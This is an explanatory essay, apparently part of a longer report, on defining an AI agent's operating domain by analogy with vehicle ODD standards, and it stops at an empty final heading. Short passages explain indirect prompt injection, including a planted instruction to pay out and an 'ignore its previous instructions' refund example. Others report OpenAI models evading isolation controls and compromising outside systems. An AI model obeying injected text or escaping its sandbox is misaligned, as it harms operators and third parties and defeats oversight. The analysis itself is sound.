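# Environment and Configuration in Defining an AI Agent's Operating Domain

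## Operating domains, AI agents and the question between them

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system, or one of its features, is designed to operate. If a feature is designed to drive a car on motorways in dry weather, wet roads and town streets are outside its ODD.

Standards bodies word the definition differently, but most mention roads, weather, time of day and traffic. An ODD can belong to a single feature, so one car can have several. A car that can park itself and drive itself on motorways has two ODDs, and in a supermarket car park it is inside the parking ODD but outside the motorway one. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) also applies its six levels of driving automation by feature, so a car's level at any moment depends on which feature is running.

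Several writers want a similar statement for AI systems outside driving. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes an ODD for AI-based systems in general, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and criticizes AI auditors for paying little attention to the range of conditions in which a system operates. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the idea to banks and insurers, where the domain covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. Its preliminary list has fifty-two use cases.

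An AI agent's operating domain is the stated set of conditions under which its developers have designed a particular configuration of the agent to work and have shown that it does.

### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in and produces text. It cannot look up an order or send an email. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three core components of a system that can: the model, which does the reasoning; tools, which are functions the model can call to read from or act on something outside itself; and instructions, which are written guidelines for how the agent should behave.

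The part of an agent that connects the model to its environment is usually called the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes it as basically running a loop. The harness sends the model a prompt, the model requests an action, and the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model sees next. The loop ends when the model requests no further action or reaches a limit.

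Two more parts, credentials and limits, are easily left out of short lists. Credentials are the usernames, passwords and API keys (passwords for programs) that let the agent into other services. *MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious tools, counts them among an agent's persistent components, along with the model, memory and knowledge base. Limits restrict what the agent may do or how long it may run. OpenAI advises developers to cap retries and to require human approval for sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, until the agent has earned some trust.

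Authors define the harness differently. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) starts from the equation "Agent = Model + Harness" but puts almost everything into the harness, including the prompts, the tools and even the choice of model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) compares the model to an engine, and the harness supplies whatever else is needed to make a drivable vehicle, such as a catalogue of tools, a memory and safety limits. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, including tool interfaces, standing instructions, permissions and the sandbox, which is the technical boundary around the files and networks the agent can access. They record the model separately. A narrower definition is handier for asking what belongs where. It limits the harness to the software that feeds the model text, runs its tool calls and manages its memory, and treats tools,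 credentials and limits as separate items.

An agent's configuration is everything set by its developer or its deployer (whoever puts the agent to work): the model version, instructions, harness, list of tools, credentials and limits. It makes sense to treat these settings together because the model alone predicts rather little about how the agent will perform. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of fifty mobile-programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one coding harness, OpenCode, and 12% with another, Cursor. That is one task against six, and they warn that nobody matched the computing effort on the two sides, so the sixfold ratio deserves little weight by itself. But the harness also made a difference on the hard tasks of another benchmark, CORE-Bench, where GPT-4o solved 21.5% with a harness made for the job and 6.7% with a general-purpose one.

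Safety results also seem to change with the harness and system prompt. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised outside systems. OpenAI then built a new evaluation. In preliminary experiments, the models' propensity to attack out-of-scope systems could fall more than a hundredfold when a production harness and system prompt replaced the research set-up. Gertler and colleagues, who report the figure, note that it comes from OpenAI and applies only to that evaluation.

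All these comparisons change the configuration and keep the task roughly constant. Finding an operating domain instead requires keeping the configuration fixed while varying the agent's surroundings. Gertler and colleagues deliberately exclude those surroundings, such as the codebase that a coding agent modifies, from the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, similarly excludes the goal and the environment from the agent as a whole, treating them as conditions of a particular run.

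### A refund agent

Suppose a retailer sets up an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has three tools: one looks up an order, one issues a refund of up to $200, and one reads and answers email. Its only credential is for the retailer's account with a payments provider. The retailer has picked a model version and a harness, and has written instructions based on its returns policy.

Such an agent is ordinary. OpenAI suggests refund approval as a good use for an agent because it requires judgment about exceptions. The sample code in its guide includes an order-management agent with one tool for tracking an order and another for starting a refund. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on rule-based safeguards, describes an airline's support agent that has ticket lookup and refund tools but no internet access.

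Now suppose the retailer leaves every one of these settings alone. A lot can still change.

The order-lookup tool calls a fixed address, and the retailer's engineers can connect that address to either a test copy of the order database or the live one. The test copy might hold a few hundred tidy, made-up orders. The live database has orders shipped in three parcels, orders paid for half with gift cards, and orders that staff are editing when the tool looks them up. The database is a target system, a general term for any database, account, machine or service that the agent's actions read or change.

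Anyone who has the address can write to the inbox. At first the messages come from customers, but later some come from other companies' agents, which can send claims at any hour and answer each refusal with a better-worded claim. A counterparty is a person, organisation or other agent that the agent deals with and that can respond. Although the retailer has not changed the email tool, the agent now has a kind of counterparty it may never have encountered in testing.

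The contents of the messages also matter. A customer may simply write that a kettle arrived broken, or may also attach a courier's report. Someone else may have written that report, and it may contain an instruction for the agent to pay the full amount at once. Security researchers call this trick indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that an agent reads and the model may follow them as if they came from its operator. OpenAI's guide illustrates the cruder, direct version, in which a user tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. A content source is the origin of the text, files or data that an agent reads, and attachments add new ones.

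Each of these is an environment attribute, a property of the world the agent acts in that can change while the agent's configuration stays the same. The configuration still affects how exposed the agent is to them. Without the email tool, the agent would never see an attachment, and the $200 ceiling limits what a dishonest counterparty can get from any one refund. An agent's reach is the set of situations it can get into, given its configuration. An operating domain has to pick out the situations within that reach where somebody has grounds for thinking the agent works.

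### The charge of a category mistake

An auditor asks the retailer under what conditions the refund agent works. The retailer replies that the agent can look up orders, issue refunds of up to $200 and handle email. The reply is true, but it seems to answer a different question, about what the agent can do.

One possible error here is what Ryle (1949) called a "category-mistake", which is to present facts of one logical type as if they belonged to another. In *Descartes' myth*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, he accused the followers of Descartes of making this mistake. His best-known illustration is a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge for the first time, who is shown colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums, scientific departments and offices, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way in which everything he has seen is organised, but he counted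 it as another member of the class that the colleges and libraries belong to.

The foreigner does not yet know how to use the word "University". Ryle was more interested in people who use a concept competently in familiar cases but misplace it in abstract thinking. His example is a student of politics who can tell the Cabinet, Parliament and the Church of England apart, but gets stuck when asked how the Church of England is connected with the British Constitution, because he takes the Constitution for another institution. If engineers who write operating domains for agents are making a category mistake, it is the student's kind. They know what a tool is. The charge would be that they list tools under headings such as "operating conditions", as if a carmaker answered a question about roads and weather by describing the brakes.

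Ryle also gives a rough test, which is that terms of the same category can be joined by one "and". A shopper can buy a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. His comic example is the lady who "came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair", where "in" changes meaning halfway through. For the retailer, a similar sentence would be "the agent works with human customers and a refund tool". It is much less comic, if it is comic at all, but "with" does seem to change meaning in the same way.

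It would be rash to rely much on the charge that including tools in an operating domain is a category mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* credits Ryle with coining the term, but reports that nobody has a satisfactory definition of it and that the exact relation between his philosophical targets and stock examples such as "The number two is blue" is "not entirely clear". An operating domain that includes tools is not nonsense in the way that a blue number is. A more modest charge is that a list of tools is the wrong kind of answer to a question about conditions, and whether even that holds depends on what tools and permissions are.

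The question matters for existing frameworks. *SecODD* (2026), which adapts the ODD to agents that defend computer networks, defines the domain by asset classes, time windows, levels of data sensitivity and permitted responses, such as raising an alert or isolating a machine. The domain therefore covers both what the agent may do and when it acts. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, defines the domain as a certified subset of the states of the world. Rules still affect this domain by determining which states it includes. If hospital policy bars a robot from a crowded corridor at certain hours, the corridor at those hours is outside the domain, even though the robot could physically drive down it.

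One view is that tools and permissions describe the agent. A permission is a rule that allows a given agent to perform a given operation on a given resource. Most of the lists of parts support this view, since OpenAI counts tools among the core components and Gertler and colleagues put the permission model inside the harness. On this view, if the retailer raises the refund ceiling from $200 to $500, it has a differently configured agent in the same environment, and it has to ask how much of the old test evidence still applies.

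Alternatively, tools could be part of the agent's environment. The payments provider runs the service behind the refund tool, and can change or withdraw it without asking the retailer. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and their risks, describes tools as external services and interfaces that an agent uses to act on the world, although it also says that the system instructions define which tools the agent may use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* goes further for systems of several agents, and counts the messages, delegated tasks and credential transfers between them as part of the evaluated environment. On this view, a specification can correctly list the refund service among the operating conditions.

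The remaining possibility is that permissions are relations between the agent and its environment. "May refund up to $200" is incomplete until one knows which agent may give the refund and for whose orders, much as "is married" is incomplete without a spouse. The documentation for OpenFGA, a system for managing authorisation, takes a somewhat similar view. For outside services such as Slack or GitHub, it advises developers to model permissions around the tools and resources that an agent can access, and to make them narrower than the external credential allows. The retailer's payments credential might well allow refunds of any size on any order, in which case the $200 rule holds between this agent and that account. Raising the limit to $500 would then change what the agent may do to the payments account, without changing the agent's model or the account itself. A specification with one page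 for the agent and another for its conditions would need somewhere to record that permission.

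## What vehicle standards put in an operational design domain

Most of what vehicle standards list in an ODD is facts about roads, weather and traffic. If that were all they listed, the retailer could copy the pattern and leave the refund agent's tools and permissions out of its operating domain. But the standards also include a few other items, and one of them, a cap on the vehicle's own speed, looks similar to the retailer's $200 ceiling.

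SAE International's 2021 definition of an ODD lists restrictions of environment, geography and time of day as examples of operating conditions, along with the "requisite presence or absence" of certain traffic or roadway characteristics. The list is open, since it is introduced by "including, but not limited to", and the definition does not use the word "external". ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that standardises data formats, quotes SAE's wording in its work on OpenODD, a language for writing ODDs that software can read.

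ASAM gives the example of a slow shuttle whose ODD might be a set of fixed routes through a town, with pedestrians and cyclists on them.

### A claim about one feature

ASAM uses "ODD" for the conditions the manufacturer intends the system to handle, and treats its occasional use for the real conditions on a road as a misuse. It also insists that a feature has exactly one ODD, so a motorway feature that works by day and by night has one ODD that includes both, rather than one for each. In practice, this means there is one boundary to test, and the feature has to cope with every combination of conditions inside it.

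The manufacturer sets the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD). In September 2020 the American co-chair of a United Nations working group on automated vehicles reported agreement on this, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Regulators may restrict the ODD further. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, explains in its best practice on describing ODDs that the manufacturer's choice can depend on a technology, a use case or a business model. So a manufacturer might leave out night driving because its cameras are weak in the dark or because nobody wants to pay for a night service, and an outsider could not tell which from the ODD alone.

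People other than manufacturers can also write ODDs. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of an international standard for describing ODDs, gives the example of a city council that includes one in its specification when it buys an automated transport service. The council's ODD is a requirement rather than a manufacturer's claim, and the draft calls for developers to compare their ODD with stakeholders' needs before deployment. The draft applies mainly to driving automation at levels 3 and 4. Level 5 automation has no operating restrictions, and the 2023 edition of *Road Vehicles* still describes its ODD as unlimited.

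An ODD also differs from the dynamic driving task, which is the engineering term for the work of driving. ISO separates the split-second part of this task, such as small corrections to steering and braking, from the manoeuvres that get a car through the circumstances directly ahead. The six levels of automation depend on who has which role in the task, whereas the ODD limits where and when the feature performs it. For example, a feature that overtakes, but only on motorways, does more of the task in a narrower domain than one that keeps its lane but never overtakes. A European Commission document on exemptions for automated vehicles combines the two ideas by requiring a vehicle in automated mode to take over all the driving tasks in the situations one can reasonably expect in its operational domain.

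Both ideas concern design rather than what happens on a particular trip. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Similarly, getting through a snowstorm does not add snow to a feature's ODD.

### The place of deployment and the conditions of the moment

If a manufacturer designs a shuttle to handle only light rain, which ISO defines as less than 2.5 mm an hour, an operator may still want to run it in a town that gets thunderstorms. ISO calls the real conditions a system may meet where it is deployed the target operational domain. In this example, that domain includes thunderstorms, which are outside the shuttle's ODD. The current operational domain is the set of conditions the shuttle is experiencing at a given moment.

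Any of the three domains can extend beyond the others. If the town never has snow, a shuttle that can handle snow has a wider ODD than it needs in that respect. The shuttle can also stay inside its ODD for a whole dry month even though part of its target operational domain lies outside it. ISO expects some mismatch in every real deployment because no written ODD will cover everything that can happen in a place. It therefore asks for an ODD with an objective boundary and a system that can fall back safely when it reaches that boundary.

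While driving, the system has to measure the conditions around it in near real time and compare them with the ODD. If it is about to leave the ODD, it can bring the vehicle to a safe state (a "minimal risk condition"), ask a person to take over, or switch to a mode with lower performance. In trials, a safety operator or a dispatcher may do the monitoring instead. Manufacturers may also include a time limit in a boundary, for example by allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain. ISO calls for tests on both sides of the boundary, including tests that the system refuses to switch on outside its ODD.

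The Commission's document uses "Operational Domain" for the automated driving mode, while ISO and ASAM use the same term for the real world, so anyone comparing specifications has to check which meaning applies.

An ODD is also less specific than a test scenario. In one of ASAM's examples, the ODD consists of a divided single-lane road, a T-junction and passenger cars. Specifying how the cars behave, such as one pulling out of the junction, turns it into a scenario. One ODD can therefore cover many scenarios, and a developer whose ODD includes a T-junction has to test many of them.

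### Scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements

ISO divides the attributes of an ODD into three groups and gives them equal importance.

| Group | What it covers | Headings under it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed position | Zones; drivable area (type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge, surface); junctions (roundabouts, intersections); basic, special and temporary structures |
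| Environmental conditions | Weather and atmosphere, plus connectivity | Outside air temperature; wind, rainfall and snowfall; particulates; illumination; connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Traffic agents; subject vehicle |

Something counts as scenery if it stays in one place, even if its state changes. Examples are a bridge that opens for ships and a road whose traffic direction changes with the time of day.

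This helps to explain the oddest entry in the table, which lists the subject vehicle (the automated vehicle itself) as a dynamic element alongside other traffic. The groups sort things by whether they move, not by whether they belong to the system or its environment. The table is therefore weak evidence about where ISO would draw that line, and the entry does not show that ISO regards the car as part of its own surroundings.

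Under the rules for using the list, including a general attribute also includes everything under it. A manufacturer that puts "rainfall" in the ODD is therefore claiming that the feature can handle heavy rain. If it can handle only light rain, the manufacturer must specify light rain. Stakeholders may add attributes if they put them in the right group, justify the placement and supply an objective way to measure them.

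Statements in an ODD can include an attribute, exclude it, or make one attribute depend on another. ASAM concedes that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, but it requires a description to place every attribute on whatever list it uses either inside or outside the boundary. Writers can meet this requirement by choosing a default. Under a permissive default, anything they do not mention is inside the ODD, and under a restrictive default it is outside. An ODD that omits fog therefore permits driving in fog under the first default and forbids it under the second.

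Regulators are still considering dependencies between ODD parameters. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (April 2026), a proposal from a department of the University of Warwick, suggested new wording for the part of the UN guidance on automated driving that covers these dependencies. The new wording refers to "attributes and their respective values", since a dependency can hold between particular values. For example, rain may not affect a speed rule until it reaches a certain intensity.

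### The vehicle's own speed

ISO illustrates a dependency with a system that may drive at up to 70 km/h when there is no rain and up to 40 km/h when there is. The example treats both rain and speed as attributes of the ODD, even though only the speed belongs to the vehicle. ASAM does the same, and names the vehicle's designated speed as the main dynamic element of an ODD besides other traffic.

It makes sense to state weather and speed together because a car's braking distance depends on both. Ignoring reaction time, that distance is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is the car's speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With illustrative values for μ of 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, a car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop in the dry and 48 in the wet. At 40 km/h in the wet, it needs about 16. We therefore can't say whether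 the system can handle rain without specifying a speed, because the speed determines how far ahead the sensors have to see.

Written as a set, with r for rainfall in mm an hour and v for speed in km/h, and combining ISO's two examples, the ODD would be

{r = 0 and v ≤ 70} or {0 < r < 2.5 and v ≤ 40}.

A car doing 60 km/h leaves this set when it starts to rain, and can re-enter it by slowing to 40 while it is still raining. It can also leave the set on a dry day by accelerating to 80, with no change in its surroundings. The car can control its speed but not the rain. ISO's draft uses this difference when it calls for the system or its dispatcher to reduce speed to stay within the ODD.

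The manufacturer sets the speed cap, so the cap is part of the vehicle's configuration, much as a spending limit set by a developer is part of an agent's. The vehicle's speed at a given moment is behaviour. Neither the cap nor the speed is an attribute of the environment.

An ODD that includes speed is hard to treat as a description of the world alone, because choosing the speed is part of what the driving automation system does. Tyres fit that view fairly well. SAE International distinguishes three actors in driving, which are the human user, the driving automation system, and the other vehicle systems and components. The rest of the car is therefore separate from the driving automation system, even where the two share a processor, and an ODD could mention the tyres and bodywork as part of the system's surroundings without describing the system.

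### Connectivity, maps, loads and broken sensors

Connectivity is a slightly awkward fit among the weather conditions because it depends on the car as well as the place. Two cars on the same stretch of road at the same time are in the same rain, but one may have a data connection while the other has none, because they use different networks or one has an older modem. An ODD that requires a connection depends on both the local coverage and the car's modem. An ODD that requires coverage by a named network at a stated signal strength describes only the place, with the implicit assumption that the car has the right equipment.

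Manufacturers can translate a requirement for a digital map in a similar way. The map is data that the system carries, so it belongs with the equipment. But a manufacturer can express the limit as a list of mapped streets, which SAE's definition allows as a geographical restriction. The translation is imperfect because the list goes out of date when a street changes and the map isn't updated.

Weight and height are properties of the vehicle, and they change when somebody hitches a trailer or fits a roof box. DGITM (2022), a review of ODD descriptions by the French transport ministry, mentions weight and size restrictions as an example of traffic rules, alongside maximum speed. Treated this way, a limit posted at a bridge is a feature of the road, and the vehicle either meets it or doesn't. However, a towing vehicle also takes longer to stop, which road signs don't cover. A manufacturer that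 wanted to allow for trailers would need a dependency like the one for rain, with a lower speed for a heavier load.

A sensor that fails mid-journey is the hardest of these to put into an ODD. ISO has the system compare "external conditions" with its ODD, and a failed camera changes no external condition, so the car would seem to be inside its ODD yet no longer fit to drive there. ASAM's requirements suggest a way to handle this. ASAM wants a safety engineer to be able to divide the ODD into sub-areas and see which failures could lead to hazards in each. Losing a camera might rule out driving at night but still allow driving during the day. The failure would still be treated as part of the system's condition, but it would shrink the set of external conditions in which the car may keep driving.

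Working sensors get much the same treatment. Hawkins's *Practical guidance*, from a safety programme at the University of York, gives the example of cameras that perform poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, and recommends including details of lighting in the ODD. The ODD then records this limit as a lighting condition, although its cause is inside the vehicle. Hawkins also traces some limits to the vehicle's driving performance.

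Lists of ODD attributes differ. According to DGITM, the approaches it reviewed all describe the static surroundings, typically the geometry of the road. They vary on visibility, traffic density, traffic rules, signs, connectivity and the vehicle's behaviour, both in normal driving and in response to events. The disagreement therefore isn't limited to properties of the vehicle, since visibility is not one. Disagreement over an attribute may reflect only how much detail the writers wanted, not a different theory of environments. The wording also differs between British and international documents. BSI, the British standards body, calls the ODD an "operating environment", while the ISO draft uses "operating conditions".

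### A footnote at the United Nations

The same question came up in the UN working group on Functional Requirements for Automated Vehicles (FRAV). China had been uneasy about the term ODD for some time. An American representative told the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, in a report on GlobalAutoRegs, that China had proposed a separate term, "Operational Design Conditions", because ODD did not cover dependence on the status of the driver. ISO's draft likewise leaves the driver's role out of the ODD.

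In April 2023 China submitted amendments to the group's safety guidelines, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as paper FRAV-39-13. Notes of a discussion of that paper appear in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*, an entry on Law Insider, a website that collects definitions from legal documents. The notes are second-hand and abbreviated, but the arguments are clear enough. China wanted a footnote stating that ODD refers only to the vehicle's external environment, and that a different term could cover all conditions together.

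The United Kingdom objected that maximum allowable speed is an ODD parameter but not an external constraint, so the footnote would be false. The Netherlands agreed, adding that the ODD of automated lane-keeping systems is limited to driving in a single lane, which is not an external condition either. SAE's representative sided with China. SAE and ISO had left the word "external" out of their definitions as unnecessary, and the representative argued that people were confusing what a system can do with the conditions it is designed for. On this account, a 60 km/h limit on the vehicle is an internal constraint, while operating on roads with speeds up to 120 km/h is an ODD condition.

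SAE's distinction matters because a car that never exceeds 60 km/h meets quite different hazards on a road where others do 120 than on one where everybody does 60. A specification that gives only one of these speeds leaves out something important. The Dutch example looks weaker than the British one, because keeping to a single lane limits the task the system performs, and the domain can omit that limit without loss if another part of the specification records it.

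The British position is still the better supported of the two as a description of current practice. ISO's draft uses maximum speed in its own example of related ODD attributes. The UN definition for lane-keeping systems, which DGITM (2022) quotes in a French-language paper on ODD descriptors, includes "speed range" among the operating conditions, though this could mean the speeds of the car or of the traffic around it.

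The group did not settle the matter. France preferred the existing definition and thought a footnote might create ambiguity, and the chair at first left the text unchanged. China and the United Kingdom then cited an update of the standards, China for its footnote on ODD and the United Kingdom because it included maximum speed. The group finally accepted China's footnote in square brackets, which in UN drafts usually mark wording that is still open.

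The UN forum adopted its regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. Under the notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months. A proposal to amend the accompanying guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, comes with a definition of the ODD as the conditions under which a feature of an automated driving system "is designed to operate". This definition does not limit the ODD to the external environment or list speed as part of it.

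### What the exceptions have in common

A vehicle's ODD mostly describes its surroundings. In ISO's draft, the subject vehicle is the only heading that plainly refers to the automated vehicle, and connectivity is the only other one that depends much on the vehicle's equipment. The draft has no headings for cameras, brakes or software versions.

The entries that do refer to the vehicle belong there because they describe things that change how difficult an outside condition is. Rain is harder to handle at 70 km/h than at 40, and a hill is harder with a trailer. The manufacturer's evidence covers a pair of conditions, such as light rain at up to 40 km/h, and dropping half of the pair would leave a claim that the evidence doesn't support. SAE's representative could reply that the speed cap should go on another page, with a reference to it from the page about rain. That is compatible with the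 physics as long as the reference is there.

Equipment appears in the ODD only as the limits it places on operating conditions. The manufacturer's cameras appear as a restriction on sunlight and its maps as a list of streets. By this precedent, a refund tool doesn't belong on the retailer's list of operating conditions, just as a camera wouldn't belong in an ODD. The $200 refund ceiling has a stronger case for inclusion. If the retailer had tested the agent on gift-card orders only for refunds of up to $50, a rule lowering the ceiling to $50 for those orders would have the same form as ISO's rule for rain.

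## Four tests for where the agent ends and its environment begins

Carmakers bolt their cameras to the car, so the people who argued over speed caps and trailers never had to argue about whether a camera was part of the car or its environment. An agent has no physical body to mark that boundary. The refund agent's model may run in one company's data centre and its harness on the retailer's own server, while the service that moves the money belongs to a payments provider. Deciding which of these make up the agent takes a rule. Reinforcement learning, metaphysics, requirements engineering, and the engineering field that verifies large systems part by part each offer one.

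### What the agent can change at will

Reinforcement learning studies systems that learn from rewards which actions to take. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a loop. At each step the agent receives a state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The function p(s′, r | s, a) describes the environment completely. It gives the probability of ending up in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. For the refund agent, s could be the text in front of the model, a could be a request to refund $80, and s′ could be the same text with the provider's reply added.

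The agent chooses a, and everything else is in p. Sutton and Barto therefore treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors, joints and sensors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton. It also includes the calculation of the reward, even if that happens inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could rewrite it could give itself the maximum. The boundary is "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge", so a Rubik's cube is still part of the environment for a player who knows exactly how it works but has yet to solve it.

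Applied to the refund agent, the rule places the instructions, the $200 cap, the harness and the list of tools in the environment, because the model cannot change them. Read literally, it even places the model version there, since the model cannot swap itself for a newer one. That would leave nothing to make the choices, so it seems fair to make an exception for the model. Even then, the agent is much smaller than the one the retailer thinks it has set up.

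Another textbook chapter, *Agents and Environments*, divides an agent into a controller and a body. The body includes the sensors and actuators, so a robot's motors are inside the agent. The body can also act without the controller, as when somebody presses a robot's stop button. The refund cap works a bit like that button, because the refund tool rejects a request for $300 whatever the model outputs.

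Sutton and Barto write that the boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes, and that in practice a designer fixes it by choosing the states, actions and rewards. In one of their exercises, a driver's actions could be movements of the steering wheel and pedals, the turning force of the tyres on the road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free, and leave the student to answer.

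The boundary can also move while the agent is working. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can evolve as an agent gains control over its environment and understands it better. That may be a good way to think about learning, but it is awkward for a specification. If an agent found a way to change its own network limits at will, the limits would become part of the agent under the control rule. This is plausible, given that OpenAI's models got past isolation controls in July 2026. A specification should still treat a sandbox as part of the environment after an agent has escaped from it.

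### What an exact copy would keep

A thing's mass depends only on the thing, while its weight also depends on what is near it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) uses this example to introduce intrinsic and extrinsic properties, and quotes a test from the philosopher David Lewis. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, but differ in their extrinsic properties if their surroundings differ. For example, an uncle's duplicate would not be an uncle in a world where he had no siblings, nieces or nephews.

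Software, unlike a person, is routinely duplicated. Suppose the retailer copies the refund agent to a server at a sister company that sells garden furniture. The copy has the same instructions, model version and $200 cap, but it deals with different customers and orders. The credential is partly intrinsic, because the copy has the same string of characters, but whether that string opens an account depends on the payments provider.

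The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes what P. T. Geach called "mere Cambridge" change. When Socrates died, Xanthippe became a widow, although his death did not in itself change anything in her. The refund agent would undergo a similar change if the provider withdrew its refund service overnight. The retailer's log of changes to the agent would be blank for that night, but the agent could no longer pay anyone.

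As a definition, the duplicate test is circular, because a perfect duplicate is presumably a thing with the same intrinsic properties. Jaegwon Kim defined an intrinsic property, in effect, as one that a thing could have even if nothing else existed, leaving aside things that exist necessarily. Lewis objected that being alone fits this definition but is not intrinsic. *Defining ‘intrinsic’* (Lewis and Langton 1999, first published 1998) repairs the definition by requiring that a thing could have the property or lack it, whether the thing is alone or accompanied. Being alone fails this test because no accompanied thing has it. The paper also excludes either-or properties that pass the test, such as being either cubical and alone or non-cubical and accompanied. Duplicates are then things that share all the remaining basic properties.

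In a later reply to critics, Langton and Lewis consider the property of being such that there is a cube, an example from Dan Marshall and Josh Parsons. A thing has this property if it is a cube or if there is a cube somewhere else. The property passes in all four cases even though it is clearly extrinsic, so the definition works only if the property counts as an either-or one, and people can disagree about that.

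This need not worry the retailer much, because an engineer can copy a folder of files without a theory of intrinsic properties. The practical problem is deciding what goes into the folder. If the agent keeps notes on past customers, a copy that includes them differs from one that doesn't, so the test works only after someone has decided what to include.

### What the project builds and what is already there

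Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with what a system should achieve. Its most useful definitions for separating an agent from its environment come from "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises for students. The environment is the part of the real world relevant to a project, and the machine is the computer-based system that the project will build and connect to that environment. Zave writes on her website that, when it comes to requirements, the environment "is the only thing". A requirement describes how the world should be, so it need not mention the machine.

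The theory uses three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, describes what people want to be true in the world. Domain knowledge, K, describes what is true of the world whether or not anyone builds the machine. A specification, S, describes what the machine does where it meets the world. The developer has to show that

S, K ⊢ R,

where the symbol ⊢ means that the statements on its left entail the one on its right. In a lift, for example, the machine's specification covers sending a control signal, while the requirement is that the lift arrives safely at the right floor. Getting from one to the other takes knowledge about motors and cables.

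For the refund agent, the three could be:

- **R:** a customer with a valid claim receives the money exactly once.
- **S:** the agent checks each claim against the order record, requests a refund if the claim is valid, and repeats the request until the provider confirms it.
- **K:** the order records are accurate. The provider eventually confirms a request that the agent keeps repeating, confirms only when it has paid, and pays no more than once per order.

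R follows from these. If a claim is valid, the accurate record shows it, so the agent sends the request and keeps sending it until the provider confirms. By then the provider has paid exactly once. Now suppose the provider does not check for duplicates. It pays after the first request, but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again and the customer receives the money twice. The agent has done what S requires. The failure is in K, which contains the facts about the world that the retailer relies on and so would also contain most of an operating domain.

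Shared phenomena are events and states that belong to both the machine and the world, such as the press of a lift button. For the refund agent, they include an arriving email, a refund request and the provider's reply. The crack in a customer's kettle belongs only to the world, so the agent can learn of it only through something shared, such as a photograph.

Jackson also sorted the parts of the world by how they respond to the machine. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, applies his three classes to agents built on language models:

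- **Causal domains** react predictably, because of physical laws or the way somebody designed them. They cannot refuse a command, but the agent should still check that it worked, for example by waiting for the confirmation email after booking a train.
- **Biddable domains** are mainly people, who can refuse. The agent can only propose something and wait for an answer.
- **Lexical domains** are stored information such as manuals and logs, which the agent has to retrieve accurately.

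The payments service is a causal domain, the customer is biddable, and the returns policy is lexical. Other items fit these categories less well. Park describes lexical domains as static, but staff may be editing an order record when the agent looks it up. An email attachment is lexical in form, but the person who wrote it may have chosen every word to influence the agent.

Park argues that nobody can fix S in advance for such an agent, because its model is an opaque, random process and its users' requests are vague. His example is an assistant that receives the message "Prepare for my business trip to Busan next week". It combines the message with the company's travel rules and the traveller's past preferences into a specification for that moment. After booking, it checks that the tickets have arrived, asks the traveller to approve the trip, and stores the result for next time. Park writes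 the argument as a limit in which successive specifications and growing knowledge together come to entail R. He says the equation proves this but gives no derivation, and nothing in the loop guarantees that the model will write a better specification after learning more facts. The travel assistant and his other example, an agent that manages factory equipment, are designs that he does not report running.

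His designs still help show what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment. Each has a "job description" with headings for the requirement, world, machine, specification and knowledge. Permissions go under the machine, so the authority to make temporary bookings belongs to the assistant, while the airlines' booking services belong to the world. The factory example is less consistent. A small agent can stop the equipment beside it within moments, and a central agent diagnoses faults and writes reports. Park's job description lists the small agent as part of the world, but the accompanying diagram makes both agents part of the machine. Either can be right, since the small agent is part of what the factory installs, and the central agent also has to deal with it.

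The test also fits poorly when a project buys its main part. The retailer's project chose its model but did not construct it. If the retailer's settings name a family of models and the supplier decides which release responds, the model, like the environment, can change overnight while the configuration stays the same. If the settings name an exact release instead, the project decides the model version.

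### What a component assumes and what it promises

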